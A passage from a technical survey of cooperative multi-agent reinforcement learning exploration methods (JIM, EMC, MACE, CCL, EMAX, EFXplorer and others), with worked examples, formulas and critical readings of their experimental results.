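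In three cooperative tasks where agents had to communicate, MARCO needed up to 20 times fewer samples than leading model-free methods. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a related method, a version of R-max adapted to Dec-POMDPs, needs a number of samples polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions. The proof does not cover MARCO itself, and it assumes finite sets of states, actions and observations, episodes of limited length, and observations fully determined by the state.

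As with the earlier team version of R-max, the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. It also limits only the steps taken in the real environment. Finding the best policies once the model is known remains as hard as before, so MARCO uses ordinary learning methods inside the model and finds only an approximate solution. Policies can also learn to exploit errors in the model and then fail in the real environment. MARCO reduces this risk by training them in a randomly chosen copy of the model each time, but an error that all the copies share produces no disagreement, so the exploration policies have no incentive to test it.

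## 2021 to 2026: novelty of the whole team and each agent's share in it

A team can be in a new situation even when each member is somewhere familiar. Suppose agent A has stood on the switch 100 times and agent B has stood in front of the door 100 times, but never at the same moment. If the novelty reward is 1/N^0.7, where N is the number of times an agent has been in its own position, each agent receives about 0.04 for being there. If N were instead the number of times the team had been in that pair of positions, the reward would be 1 the first time they are there together, which is also the first time B finds the door open.

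Between 2021 and 2026, several groups tried to reward agents for reaching situations that were new to the team as a whole. A team can encounter so many joint situations that estimating how new each one is becomes difficult. If all agents share the reward for a discovery, the reward also doesn't indicate which agent made it.

### Scoring joint observations

*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues, 2024) introduced JIM, a method that combines all the agents' observations into one list and measures the novelty of that list. JIM uses centralised training with decentralised execution and adds the same novelty reward to every agent's task reward.

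When the joint observation changes from o to o′, the novelty reward is

max( e(o′) − α e(o), 0 ) × √( 2b(o′) )

The error e comes from random network distillation and is large for combinations unlike those the team has seen in training. The first factor therefore rewards the team for moving from familiar combinations to unfamiliar ones. With α = 0.5, the factor is 0.7 for a step that raises the error from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0 for the step back.

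The second factor compares the new observation with the rest of the current episode, so that the team doesn't keep returning to the same few situations. It uses

b(o′) = ψ(o′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ψ(o′)

where the network ψ summarises a joint observation as a vector, and the matrix C adds up ψψᵀ over the earlier steps of the episode, plus a constant λ on the diagonal. Suppose the summary has two numbers and λ = 1. After nine steps at (1, 0), b is 0.1 for staying there and 1 for moving to (0, 1), so the second factor is 0.45 for staying and 1.41 for moving. Neither factor requires the team to meet exactly the same observation twice, so the method also works in continuous environments.

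Toquebiau and colleagues added JIM to QMIX and compared it with plain QMIX and with a local version of JIM that applies the same formula to each agent's own observations. In their first test, two agents move along a line of 40 positions and receive a reward that depends on where they both are. One combination gives a reward of 12, but the reward falls steeply around it. In one version of the test, when one agent is in its best position, the reward is positive only if the other is within three steps of its own best position. Beyond the peak, the reward starts at about −9 and rises gradually towards 0 at the opposite corner of the space of joint positions, so agents that follow the reward end up far from the peak.

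Local novelty soon fades here because each agent has only 40 positions to visit, while the pair has 1,600 combinations of positions. Over 15 runs at each of three difficulty levels, JIM did best, the local version came second and plain QMIX came last. In a four-agent version, JIM found the best outcome in 8 of 11 runs, plain QMIX in 2 and the local version in none.

The combination helped in one of two simulated robot tasks. In the first, agents had to push a box to a landmark, which one agent could do alone, and JIM did no better than local novelty. In the second, two agents each had to choose a landmark. The team received 10 per step if both stood on red, 2 if both were on blue and 1 if both were on yellow. It also received 0.5 if only one agent stood on blue or yellow, so each agent could earn a little without the other. JIM led both agents to red in more than half of 11 runs and to blue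 in the rest, while local novelty led them to red in only two.

Toquebiau and colleagues describe JIM as the first method to reward exploration of joint observations, but Iqbal and Sha had already tried counting joint positions and found that this slowed learning in their treasure tasks. In later experiments, individual novelty also worked better than joint novelty on some tasks. JIM measures novelty better than a joint count does, but both reward new combinations that don't help the team.

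### Curiosity about each agent's value

CMAE and formation-aware exploration reduced the number of combinations by describing the team's situation with fewer variables. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, looked instead for a signal that is strong where agents affect each other. They argued that curiosity about the global state spreads the search over too many combinations, while curiosity about each agent's own observations doesn't lead the agents to coordinate.

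Their method, EMC, learns a value function Qᵢ for each agent from the task reward, in such a way that the agents' values add up to the team's value. A second set of networks tries to predict these values, and the whole team receives the average prediction error as a reward:

(1/n) Σ ‖Q̂ᵢ − Qᵢ‖

An agent's value depends on what its teammates do. Suppose two agents each choose whether to enter a goal cell, and the team receives 10 if both enter, −2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. While both choose at random, the team receives 4 on average when a given agent enters and 1.5 on average over all outcomes. That agent's individual value for entering is 4 − 1.5/2 = 3.25. (With n agents, the formula subtracts (n − 1)/n of the overall average and has a further term that cancels out across the team.) Once both agents enter 90% of the time, the value rises to 8.8 − 3.87 = 4.93. A network that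 still predicts 3.25 is now wrong, and its error gives the team a curiosity reward at the goal even though neither agent has seen anything new there.

Zheng and colleagues tested this idea on an 11-by-12 grid, where a wall kept two agents from seeing each other until they were close to their goals. The team received a reward of 10 if both arrived at the same moment and a penalty if only one did. When the penalty was small, curiosity about the global state or about individual histories was enough. With a penalty of 2, EMC found the best policy and both alternatives failed, in the median of six runs.

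The signal is limited in tasks with very sparse rewards because the individual values learn only from the task reward. They can't indicate where agents affect each other until the team has received some reward or penalty. In the grid task, the penalty for arriving alone may have helped the signal point to the goals early on.

EMC also stores the best return the team has obtained from each state and pulls its value estimates towards that return. Noise can make the stored returns misleading, a problem that Lauer and Riedmiller's optimistic learners also had, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that random environments may cause problems. They tested the full method on 17 StarCraft II battles, where it was the best on up to six and fell behind on three. Without the curiosity reward, EMC did equally well on easier battles but failed on a very hard one.

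### One number from each teammate

JIM and EMC rely on a central program during training. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) studies agents that learn separately and can send each other only one number per step. In its method, MACE, each agent sends the novelty of its own observation, and its novelty reward is the sum of all the agents' numbers.

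For small grids, novelty is defined as 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the cell. If A is in a cell it has visited 100 times and B enters a new one, their novelties are 0.01 and 1, and each agent receives the sum, 1.01. This gives A a reason to stay on the switch while B explores beyond the door. But A would receive the same reward if it had done nothing to help B. The sum also violates Iqbal and Sha's condition of inner-directedness, because an agent can keep receiving a high reward in a place it knows well as long as its teammate finds new ones.

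Jiang and colleagues admit that the sum also misses new combinations of familiar places. If each agent has visited its current cell 100 times, each receives 0.02, even if the combination is new. The problem is smaller in Jiang and colleagues' grid tasks because each agent observes which doors are open. When A first stands on the switch while B is at the door, B sees the door open from a familiar cell, which counts as a new observation.

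To give agents credit for helping, MACE adds a second reward, which agent i receives for its effect on teammate j:

zⱼ ln [ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, zⱼ) / π(aᵢ | oᵢ) ]

Here zⱼ is the discounted novelty that j collects from this step to the end of the episode. The policy π gives the probability that agent i would take action aᵢ, and p is the probability that it took this action given what j went on to collect. Suppose A steps towards the switch half the time overall, but 90% of the time in cases where B later collects a novelty of 5. A then receives 5 ln(0.9/0.5), or 2.9, for that step. If A's action is unrelated to B's discoveries, the two probabilities are equal and A receives nothing for them.

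The factor zⱼ separates useful influence from influence in general. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two states in which an agent's choice strongly affects how much novelty a teammate collects. The likely amounts are 1 and 5 in the first state, and 5 and 9 in the second. Mutual information is the same in both states, but the weighted version is higher in the second. Wang and colleagues' EDTI had also weighted influence by its value to the teammate, but it required agents to share their observations and actions.

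Jiang and colleagues tested MACE on three grid tasks with doors and switches, one of them for three agents. Agents rewarded only for their own novelty solved none of the tasks. Sharing novelty helped, and adding the reward for influence helped further. Replacing that reward with zⱼ alone worked less well, which suggests that it helps to base an agent's reward on whether it contributed to a teammate's discovery.

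The full MACE method also did best in a cooking game in which two agents pass ingredients across a counter. In that game, sharing novelty without the reward for influence worked better than the reward for influence without sharing. MACE's messages are short, but every agent must be able to communicate with every other during training, so the number of connections grows with the square of the team's size.

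### Three ways to measure a team's entropy

These methods differ in what they count as new, but they don't say what a team should aim for when it has no task yet. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, addressed that question with state entropy. Let dᵢ(s) be the share of its time that agent i spends in state s, and d the share of time that the team spends in each joint state. Zamboni and colleagues compared three goals:

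- The joint objective maximises H(d), so the team tries to spend equal time in every joint state.
- The disjoint objective has each agent maximise its own H(dᵢ).
- The mixture objective maximises H(d̃), where d̃ is the average of the agents' individual distributions. It requires all agents to have the same set of possible states.

The table applies them to two agents and four rooms over a long period, with each agent spending equal time in every room it visits. The highest possible entropy is ln 4 (1.39) for a single agent or the mixture, and ln 16 (2.77) for the joint state.

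| How the agents move | Each agent | Joint | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together, through all four rooms | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Independently, through all four rooms | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Independently, one in A and B, the other in C and D | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One always in A, the other through all four rooms | 0 and 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

In the first row, each agent's entropy is at its maximum, but the joint entropy is only half its maximum. The agents never separate, so they occupy just 4 of the 16 joint positions. Under the disjoint objective, neither agent could improve its own score by separating.

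Zamboni and colleagues prove that, for n agents following any fixed policies, the three measures satisfy

H(d)/n ≤ (1/n) Σ H(dᵢ) ≤ H(d̃) ≤ max H(dᵢ) + ln n ≤ H(d) + ln n

The mixture entropy can therefore exceed the joint entropy by at most ln n. Two agents reach this limit, for example, if one never leaves room A and the other never leaves room B. The joint entropy is then 0 because the team has only one joint position, while the mixture entropy is ln 2. At the other extreme, the joint entropy can be n times the mixture entropy, as in the second row of the table.

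The mixture objective distinguishes between the first three rows in a short episode, but not over a long period. Suppose two agents each visit two rooms in two steps. If they go through A and B together, each agent's entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the joint entropy is also 0.69 because the team has been in two different joint positions. If one visits A and B while the other visits C and D, those entropies stay the same, but the mixture entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

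Zamboni and colleagues also bound the difference between the score a team can expect from K episodes and the score it would get from unlimited ones. Let |S| be the number of joint states and |S̃| the number of states for one agent. Apart from factors that all three bounds share, they are

√(|S|/K) for the joint objective, √(|S̃|/K) for the disjoint one and √(|S̃|/(nK)) for the mixture.

For four agents on a grid of 100 cells, the joint bound is 1,000 times the disjoint bound, and the mixture bound is half the disjoint bound. Adding agents reduces the mixture bound in the same way as adding episodes.

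This comparison shows how the problem grows, but the bounds are too loose to predict the actual error. They also assume that the score changes at a limited rate as visit frequencies change, which isn't true of entropy when a frequency is close to zero. The proof that extra agents help treats every agent's visits as separate samples, but a hundred agents that always move together provide no more samples than one.

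Zamboni and colleagues developed trust region pure exploration (TRPE) for their experiments. Each agent scores every episode by the entropy the team achieved in it, and makes behaviour from high-scoring episodes more likely. An agent stops updating when its policy has moved a set distance from the policy that collected the data. Each agent chooses its actions based only on its own state.

The test task had two rooms, a door and two switches, and each episode lasted 50 steps. Agents with the joint objective reached many different joint positions but did not explore the rooms evenly. Agents with the disjoint objective concentrated on a small area they could reach without help. With the mixture objective, the two agents covered different parts of the map, and both mixture and joint entropy were high.

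Zamboni and colleagues then gave the agents a task reward for reaching a goal. Agents that had first trained with the mixture objective learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents without that training. Prior training with the disjoint objective was harmful because it had made the agents' behaviour almost deterministic. These results come from only four runs per method.

The mixture objective suits a search in which each place needs only one visitor. It can also encourage agents to open a door, since the cells beyond it add to the mixture. But it doesn't directly reward a combination that gives access to nothing new. For example, in Toquebiau and colleagues' landmark task, two agents standing on red together would add no more to the mixture than the same two visits made at different times.

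### Credit for a discovery

When a team shares its exploration reward, credit assignment becomes a serious problem as the team grows. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 50% chance of finding one new place at every step. The number of places found by the other 99 agents has a standard deviation of about 5, while one agent's own discovery adds only 1 to the total.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, addressed this problem for task rewards by comparing the actual outcome with one in which a single agent's part is fixed. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, describe the resulting difference reward as

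Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G is the team's reward, z is what all agents did, and z₋ᵢ leaves out agent i. Suppose G is the number of different rooms that the team has searched. If two agents both search room A, G is 1 with or without either of them, so each receives 0. If they search different rooms, G is 2 and would be 1 without either agent, so each receives 1. The reward for redundant exploration is therefore zero.

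Agogino and Tumer explain that the difference reward has two useful properties. Agent i cannot affect the second term, so any action that raises its own reward also raises the team's. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, so the agent can more easily learn what its own actions achieve.

An agent often can't see everything the formula requires. Agogino and Tumer discuss a version that ignores whatever the agent can't observe. This version is easy to learn from, but it may reward actions that don't help the team.

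Calculating G without one agent can also be difficult. If A holds a door open and B finds a new room behind it, the room stays in the record even after A's visits are deleted, so A receives no credit for it. Measuring A's real contribution requires rerunning the episode without A, where B would stay outside. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that difference rewards require either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The designer must also choose a suitable default action to replace the agent's own.

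Where such a simulator exists, replaying can be worthwhile. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compared difference rewards with a shared reward for agents fighting a fire. Difference rewards lowered the final burn score, which measures how long the cells of the map burned, from 26.6% to 20.9%, and did better in all eight pairs of runs. The agents were rewarded for fighting the fire, not for exploring, so the experiment is evidence only for the general method of assigning credit.

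### A counterfactual reward for exploration

Ayhan Alp Aydeniz, Robert Loftin and Tumer applied the same idea to exploration in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, from February 2026. Their CCL reward compares agent i's current observation oᵢ with its previous one, õᵢ, while the teammates' current observations o₋ᵢ stay the same:

ln p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − ln p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ)

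The previous observation stands in for what the agent would have seen if it had done nothing, so no simulator has to run the step again.

The probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the comparison by counting similar observations:

1. A network with fixed random weights turns each agent's observation into four numbers. Putting these together gives a point with 4n numbers for the whole team.
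2. For each agent i, the method makes a second point by replacing the agent's four numbers with those from its previous observation.
3. It finds the distance from each of the two points to its k-th nearest neighbour among the joint points in memory, and uses the larger distance as a common radius.
4. It then looks only at agent i's own four numbers and counts how many remembered observations lie within that radius of the current observation, n₁, and of the previous one, n₀.
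5. The difference in log-likelihood is approximately ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₀ + 1), where ψ now stands for the digamma function.

For whole numbers, this difference equals

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n₁) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n₀)

so it is positive when the current observation has more close matches than the previous one. Fixed random networks avoid a problem with learned ones. As the agents' policies change, so do the joint observations, and a network trained to summarise them would keep changing what counts as similar.

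Suppose the current observation has two matches and the previous one has ten. The difference is 1.5 − 2.93 = −1.43. The published algorithm reverses the sign to get 1.43, applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), to make every reward positive, and caps the result at 5. The agent therefore receives 1.64. If it had moved from an observation with two matches to one with ten, it would have received 0.21.

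This conflicts with the paper's verbal account, in which an agent earns more reward when its actual observation fits the team's joint behaviour better than the counterfactual one does. In the algorithm, an agent earns more when its current observation has fewer close matches than its previous one, which is closer to an ordinary novelty reward. The text also describes this reversal, so it isn't a misprint in the algorithm.

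The method borrows its shared radius from a standard estimator of mutual information, which may partly explain the discrepancy. In that estimator, for the same number of joint neighbours, fewer matches among an agent's own observations imply a stronger connection with its teammates' observations. The reversed sign could therefore favour coordinated behaviour, as intended. But the shared radius does not ensure equal numbers of joint neighbours, and the teammates affect the calculation only through the radius. Good results with this reward are therefore weak evidence for the paper's explanation.

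The counterfactual also fails to capture some contributions. If A stands on a switch for ten steps and its observation doesn't change, the two counts are equal and A receives ln 2, or 0.69, at every step. A would receive the same for standing still anywhere else, because the method doesn't estimate what B could have reached without A.

### Rovers that must meet at one site

Aydeniz and colleagues tested the reward on simulated rovers that search for sites of interest. A site counts only if enough rovers observe it together, and the team receives its reward at the end of the episode. The hardest tasks had one distant site, which all the rovers in a team of three to six had to observe together. They were very unlikely to meet there by chance. If each rover were near the site 10% of the time, independently of the others, three rovers would all be there in one step out of 1,000, and six in one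 step out of a million.

The alternative was local entropy, which rewards each agent for observations far from its own earlier ones. Over ten runs, rovers trained with local entropy failed in the single-site tasks, while those trained with the CCL reward learned to observe the site together. Maps of their movements show the local-entropy rovers clustering in the same areas. In the tasks with two sites and teams of six, eight or ten, only some of the rovers had to meet at a site. Local entropy did moderately well in these tasks, but CCL still did better.

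Aydeniz and colleagues also combined the two rewards. The combination learned faster in some tasks, but its advantage shrank when there was only one site. The best weight on local entropy was 0.5 in tasks where it worked moderately well by itself, and 0.1 where it failed. CCL again did better than local entropy in three other games, where three agents faced an opponent.

The exploration reward also used information from the task. When a rover came within range of a site, the method multiplied its exploration reward by the site's value. The paper gives this multiplier for CCL and for the combined reward, but not for local entropy alone. If the local-entropy rovers trained without the multiplier, it may explain part of the difference. The experiments also include no other reward based on joint observations, such as JIM, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the counterfactual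 comparison.

Aydeniz and colleagues warn that their estimates become less accurate as teams grow, which may make the reward less effective. The joint point has 12 numbers for three rovers, 24 for six and 40 for ten, while an episode of 50 steps adds at most 50 points to the memory. When few points are spread over many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours may have little in common with the team's current situation.

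## 2023 to 2026: keeping exploration from undoing what a team has learned

A novelty reward can also make a team worse at a job it already does well. Suppose robots A and B earn a task reward of 10 per episode by carrying a table together. A can vary the route and visit four new cells without dropping the table, or it can walk off and visit 15 new cells while B holds up one end. Each new cell brings a novelty reward of 1, which A's learning algorithm multiplies by a weight β and adds to the task reward.

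| A's plan | Task reward | Novelty | Sum with β = 0.5 | Sum with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the table along the usual route | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Carry it along a new route | 10 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Walk off | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |

With β = 0.5, A picks the new route and the team loses no reward, but with β = 1, A walks off. The switch happens at β = 10/11, or about 0.91, but a designer can't calculate this threshold without knowing what the agents will find. A very small weight is safe but achieves little. At β = 0.01, the new route is worth only 0.04 more than the old one, a difference that ordinary noise in the task reward can hide.

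The team can remain worse off after the novelty has faded. Suppose each robot can also do a small job alone that earns the team 3. If A leaves the table in more than 70% of episodes, holding the other end earns less than 3 on average, and B learns to do its small job instead. A then gains nothing by returning to the table and does better with a small job of its own. The team now earns 6 instead of 10, and neither robot can improve on this by changing alone. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* describes the same sequence, in which one agent's detour lowers the shared reward, its partners mistake the drop for a failure, and the joint behaviour collapses. Random exploration causes brief disturbances of this kind (alter-exploration), but a novelty reward can draw an agent away for a whole episode at a time.

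### Exploring where estimates disagree

One way to avoid the problem is to leave the task reward alone and change only how agents choose what to try. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called EMAX. For each agent, EMAX trains an ensemble of value networks, normally five. The networks start with different random weights and learn from different samples of the same experience, so at first their estimates differ.

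During training, an agent takes the action with the largest

Q_mean(h, a) + β Q_std(h, a)

where h is everything the agent has observed so far, and the two terms are the average and the standard deviation of the five estimates. Here β sets the weight on disagreement. The rule is a form of the upper confidence bound, with disagreement in place of visit counts.

Schäfer and colleagues argue that in a team, disagreement between an agent's value networks also indicates where agents need to cooperate. Suppose two agents stand next to an object that they can lift only together. Sometimes the partner lifts at the same moment and sometimes it doesn't, so networks that have seen different samples assign different values to lifting. If these values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, their average is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.23. If all five networks value walking away at 0.45, a greedy agent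 walks away, but an EMAX agent with β = 1 lifts, because it adds the standard deviation to the average and values lifting at 0.63. Once the pair reliably lifts together, the reward stops varying and the disagreement fades.

EMAX also uses the ensemble to steady the learning. Each network adjusts its estimates toward

r + γ max Q_mean(h′, a′)

so an error in one network has less effect on what the others learn. After training, the agent takes the action that most of its networks prefer. If each network chose wrongly 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would do so at most 6% of the time. Two agents that must both choose correctly would then succeed in about 89% of cases instead of 64%. Real networks share much of their experience and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual benefit is smaller.

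When agents share one reward, disagreement alone can't show which of them need to coordinate, because everyone's reward varies if any two agents fail to cooperate. Schäfer and colleagues therefore combined EMAX with QMIX and with VDN, a simpler method that represents the team's value as the sum of individual values.

The version Schäfer and colleagues published in 2025 covers 32 tasks, with five runs of each. In the 11 general-sum tasks, where each agent had its own reward, EMAX raised the final returns of independent deep Q-learners by 185%. In the 21 tasks with a shared reward, it raised the final returns of independent learners by 60%, of VDN by 47% and of QMIX by 538%.

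The figure for QMIX is so high partly because QMIX scored zero on several tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.05 to 0.32 is a gain of 540%, while the larger rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is a gain of only 60%. An average percentage can also hide complete failures. In six tasks where robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, QMIX learned nothing with or without EMAX. The number of tasks on which EMAX helped is less sensitive to low starting scores. EMAX improved the final returns of independent learners in 18 of the 21 tasks, of VDN in 16 and of QMIX in 20.

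Some of EMAX's improvement does not come from exploration. Schäfer and colleagues replaced one part of the method at a time in two tasks. In a foraging task, both the exploration rule and the averaged targets mattered. In a task with frequent rewards, where three agents spread out over three landmarks, the exploration rule made only a marginal difference. Using an ensemble of five networks nearly doubled the training time in a speed test.

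In another foraging task, the networks' disagreement, which provides the exploration signal, was about equal for every action early in training. It became higher for picking up food than for other actions only once the agents sometimes succeeded together and sometimes failed. EMAX can therefore help a team succeed more consistently after occasional successes, but it provides less guidance before the first one. It did help VDN and QMIX learn a task in which four agents must push a boulder together and no other method earned any positive reward. A failed joint push in that task brings a small penalty, which may have caused the networks to disagree before the first success. A purely random reward would also cause disagreement, even if no partner were involved.

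### Novelty as travel time

Two 2026 papers from Seoul National University present methods that keep the novelty reward but are meant to limit its harm. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, May) adjusts the reward's weight over time and between agents. EFXplorer, presented in November by Sungil Son, Hoseong Jung and colleagues, including Oh and Kim, allows exploration only as far as the team keeps up its performance.

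Both papers measure novelty by how long an agent takes to get from one state to another. Let p(y | x) be the share of its future time that an agent starting in x spends in y, with later steps counting for less. The successor distance from x to y is

d(x, y) = ln [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

If the agent always walks from x to y in T steps, the distance from x to y is T ln(1/γ). With γ = 0.99, a walk of 10 steps gives a distance of about 0.1, and a walk of 100 steps gives about 1. If the agent reaches y only one time in ten, still in T steps, the distance rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. Two neighbouring cells with a wall between them can therefore be far apart, and the distance from a valley to a hilltop can be greater than the distance back down.

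The novelty reward is the distance to the current state from whichever earlier state of the episode is closest:

min d(sₖ, sₜ) over all k < t

A state earns a high reward only if the agent seldom reaches it quickly from any of the states it has just visited. Each agent has a network that learns how quickly the agent tends to get from one state to another, using its own past states, such as its positions on a map.

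### Adjusting the weight

Oh and colleagues give agent i the reward

r + β hᵢ rᵢ

where r is the task reward, rᵢ is the agent's novelty reward, β is a weight for the whole team and hᵢ is a factor for that agent. The team's weight falls as its results improve:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) / (1 + exp(−κ(R_target − R)))

R is a moving average of the team's return, R_target is the return at which β is halfway between its limits, and κ sets how sharply β falls.

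The factor hᵢ depends on how steady the agent's novelty reward is. If this reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its quality is

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

and hᵢ is 1 + λ(quality − 0.5), with limits at both ends. In the paper's main test task, λ is 3 and the limits are 0.1 and 2. An agent with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a quality of 0.8 and a factor of 1.9. If the two numbers are the other way round, the quality is 0.2 and the factor 0.1. The reasoning is that an agent in open space collects novelty steadily, while an agent stuck in a crowd gets small, erratic amounts that depend on what its teammates happen to do.

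The rule imitates a method from communications engineering that divides transmission power among channels according to how noisy they are. The exact version of that method can cut off a noisy agent, which may then never explore again. Oh and colleagues' rule avoids this by setting a minimum. Unlike that method, the rule doesn't divide a fixed total, since all the factors can rise or fall together.

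They tested the method on seven tasks with ten runs each. In the corridor task, two groups of four agents start on opposite sides of a narrow gap and must swap sides. In tag, six agents chase two prey. Two tasks are battles in SMAX, a fast simulator modelled on StarCraft. In the other three, each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body. The table gives average returns, which aren't comparable between tasks.

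| Task | No novelty reward | Fixed β = 0.1 | Schedule for β only | Factors hᵢ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Tag | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 3,823 | 4,930 |
| Battle, 8 against 9 | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| Battle, 27 against 30 | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Ant | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,577 | 2,940 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,342 | 1,846 |
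| Half-cheetah | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,589 | 2,870 |

The full method clearly outperformed every alternative only in tag, according to Oh and colleagues' significance test. In the corridor, its results varied less than those with a fixed weight, with a standard deviation of 224 instead of 708, but the difference in average return could be due to chance. Tag is a poor example of dividing exploration between agents, because all six pursuers had novelty rewards of similar quality. The gain there more likely came from changing the amount of exploration for all the pursuers.

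In the larger battle, returns stay below 1, but the schedule responds to differences of hundreds of points, so the weight β stayed at about 0.40 throughout training. This was too high, and it ruined the team's performance when the factors were not used. With the factors, the team did well, but no better than with a fixed weight of 0.1.

The factors also depend on the novelty measure. When Oh and colleagues replaced successor distance in the corridor with policy entropy, random network distillation or visit counts, average returns fell to between −1,626 and −1,097. They explain that these measures gave all agents about the same quality, so the factors could not distinguish the agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the schedule scored −552 with successor distance even without factors. The other measures apparently also guided the agents less well.

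### Exploring without giving up the task

EFXplorer replaces the weighted sum with a constrained problem. Son and colleagues look for the joint policy π that

maximises Σ Nᵢ(π) subject to G(π) ≥ G(π̂)

where Nᵢ is the novelty that agent i collects, G is the team's task return and π̂ is the policy before the latest update. In the example with the table, walking off violates the constraint however much novelty it brings, so A takes the new route.

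To solve this problem, they use a standard device called the epigraph form. It gives each agent a number zᵢ, its exploration budget, and replaces the constraint with a minimum:

min { G(π) − G(π̂), Nᵢ(π) − zᵢ }

The first term is task progress and the second is the novelty surplus. Despite its name, the budget is the amount of novelty the agent should reach, not a limit. If A's budget is 2, the usual route scores min(0, −2) = −2, the new route min(0, 2) = 0, and walking off min(−10, 13) = −10. Because the score is the smaller of the two terms, extra novelty can't make up for a loss on the task, as it could if the terms were added.

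At every step, the algorithm compares task progress with the surplus. It measures task progress by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the chosen joint action is than the team's usual behaviour in that state. This estimate includes later rewards, so a detour that leads to enough reward later can still count as progress. The surplus is the novelty the agent can still expect to collect minus what remains of its budget. The policy learns from the task reward if the advantage is smaller than the surplus, and from the novelty reward otherwise.

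After each round of training episodes, the algorithm adjusts the budgets:

1. It keeps the episodes whose task return beat a running average of earlier good results.
2. Among these, it picks the one in which the team collected the most novelty.
3. It moves each agent's budget part of the way toward the novelty that the agent collected in that episode.
4. If no episode beat the average, the budgets stay the same.

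Suppose the average is 9, the budget is 2, and A gets novelty of 4, 15 and 6 from three episodes with task returns of 10, 0 and 9.5. The second episode doesn't qualify. Of the other two, the third has more novelty, and with a step size of 0.3 the budget becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. So only episodes that also went well can make the budget grow. The budget can also shrink, and in a battle with ten agents its average fell from 2.01 after 10 million steps to 1.74 after 20 million.

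The protection is weaker in practice than the constraint suggests. If an action has an advantage of −0.5 and the surplus is −1, the policy learns from novelty because the surplus is smaller, and it may repeat an action that hurts the task. This happens when the budget is higher than the novelty the agent is finding, which may be why a budget fixed at a high level destabilised the teams in Son and colleagues' tests. (A budget fixed at its low starting value suppressed exploration.) They prove that performance cannot fall if the advantage and the surplus are both at least zero for every state and action that occurs, but the algorithm only estimates these numbers and doesn't enforce the condition.

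Simultaneous learning adds another error, because the advantage is calculated from the states the team visited before the update, and the update changes which states it visits. The bound on this error grows in proportion to the number of agents. With γ = 0.99 and ten agents that each change 1% of their choices, the bound is about 40 times the largest possible advantage. This is too large to guarantee that an update improves the team, so the case for EFXplorer depends on experiments.

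Son and colleagues ran their experiments on SMAX, VMAS and MPE. SMAX simulates battles, VMAS simulates physical tasks such as balancing a load on a rod, and MPE simulates simple particles moving around a plane. The main comparisons used five random seeds. EFXplorer achieved higher returns than standard learners and than methods that add rewards for curiosity and influence, favour random behaviour or force agents to behave differently from each other.

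EFXplorer's advantage over a weighted sum varied widely, and was clearest in a battle of five marines against six. After 20 million steps, EFXplorer won 60% of the time, with a return of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a fixed reference score. Returns for weighted sums with β = 0.1 and β = 1 stayed near 0.30. With β = 1, the marines fought separately or split their fire, and soon died. EFXplorer's marines stayed together and drew out a few enemies at a time. In 80% of the steps with fighting, at least as many of its marines were attacking as there were enemies in range, compared with 30% and 22% for the weighted sums.

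The Lagrangian method automatically adjusts the weight on the task constraint during training. In the wheel task, four agents must turn a heavy rod at a set speed. The table shows results averaged over five settings of each method, with five seeds per setting. On two other tasks, a weighted sum did about as well.

| Measure | Weighted sum | Lagrangian | EFXplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, final return | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
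| Tag, million steps to reach 0.8 | 11.70 | never | 11.25 |
| Wheel, final return | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Wheel, million steps to reach 0.8 | 2.61 | 5.50 | 2.25 |

The weighted sum is therefore fragile only in some tasks. It was fragile in the corridor, where β = 0.1 worked but 0.02 and 1 did not, and in a task where four agents push a heavy package. EFXplorer's main benefit is that a designer doesn't have to find out in advance whether the team's task is one of these. Training a learner with EFXplorer takes about 1.7 times as long as training the same learner without it. Son and colleagues did not compare EFXplorer with the May method, although both papers use a version of the corridor.

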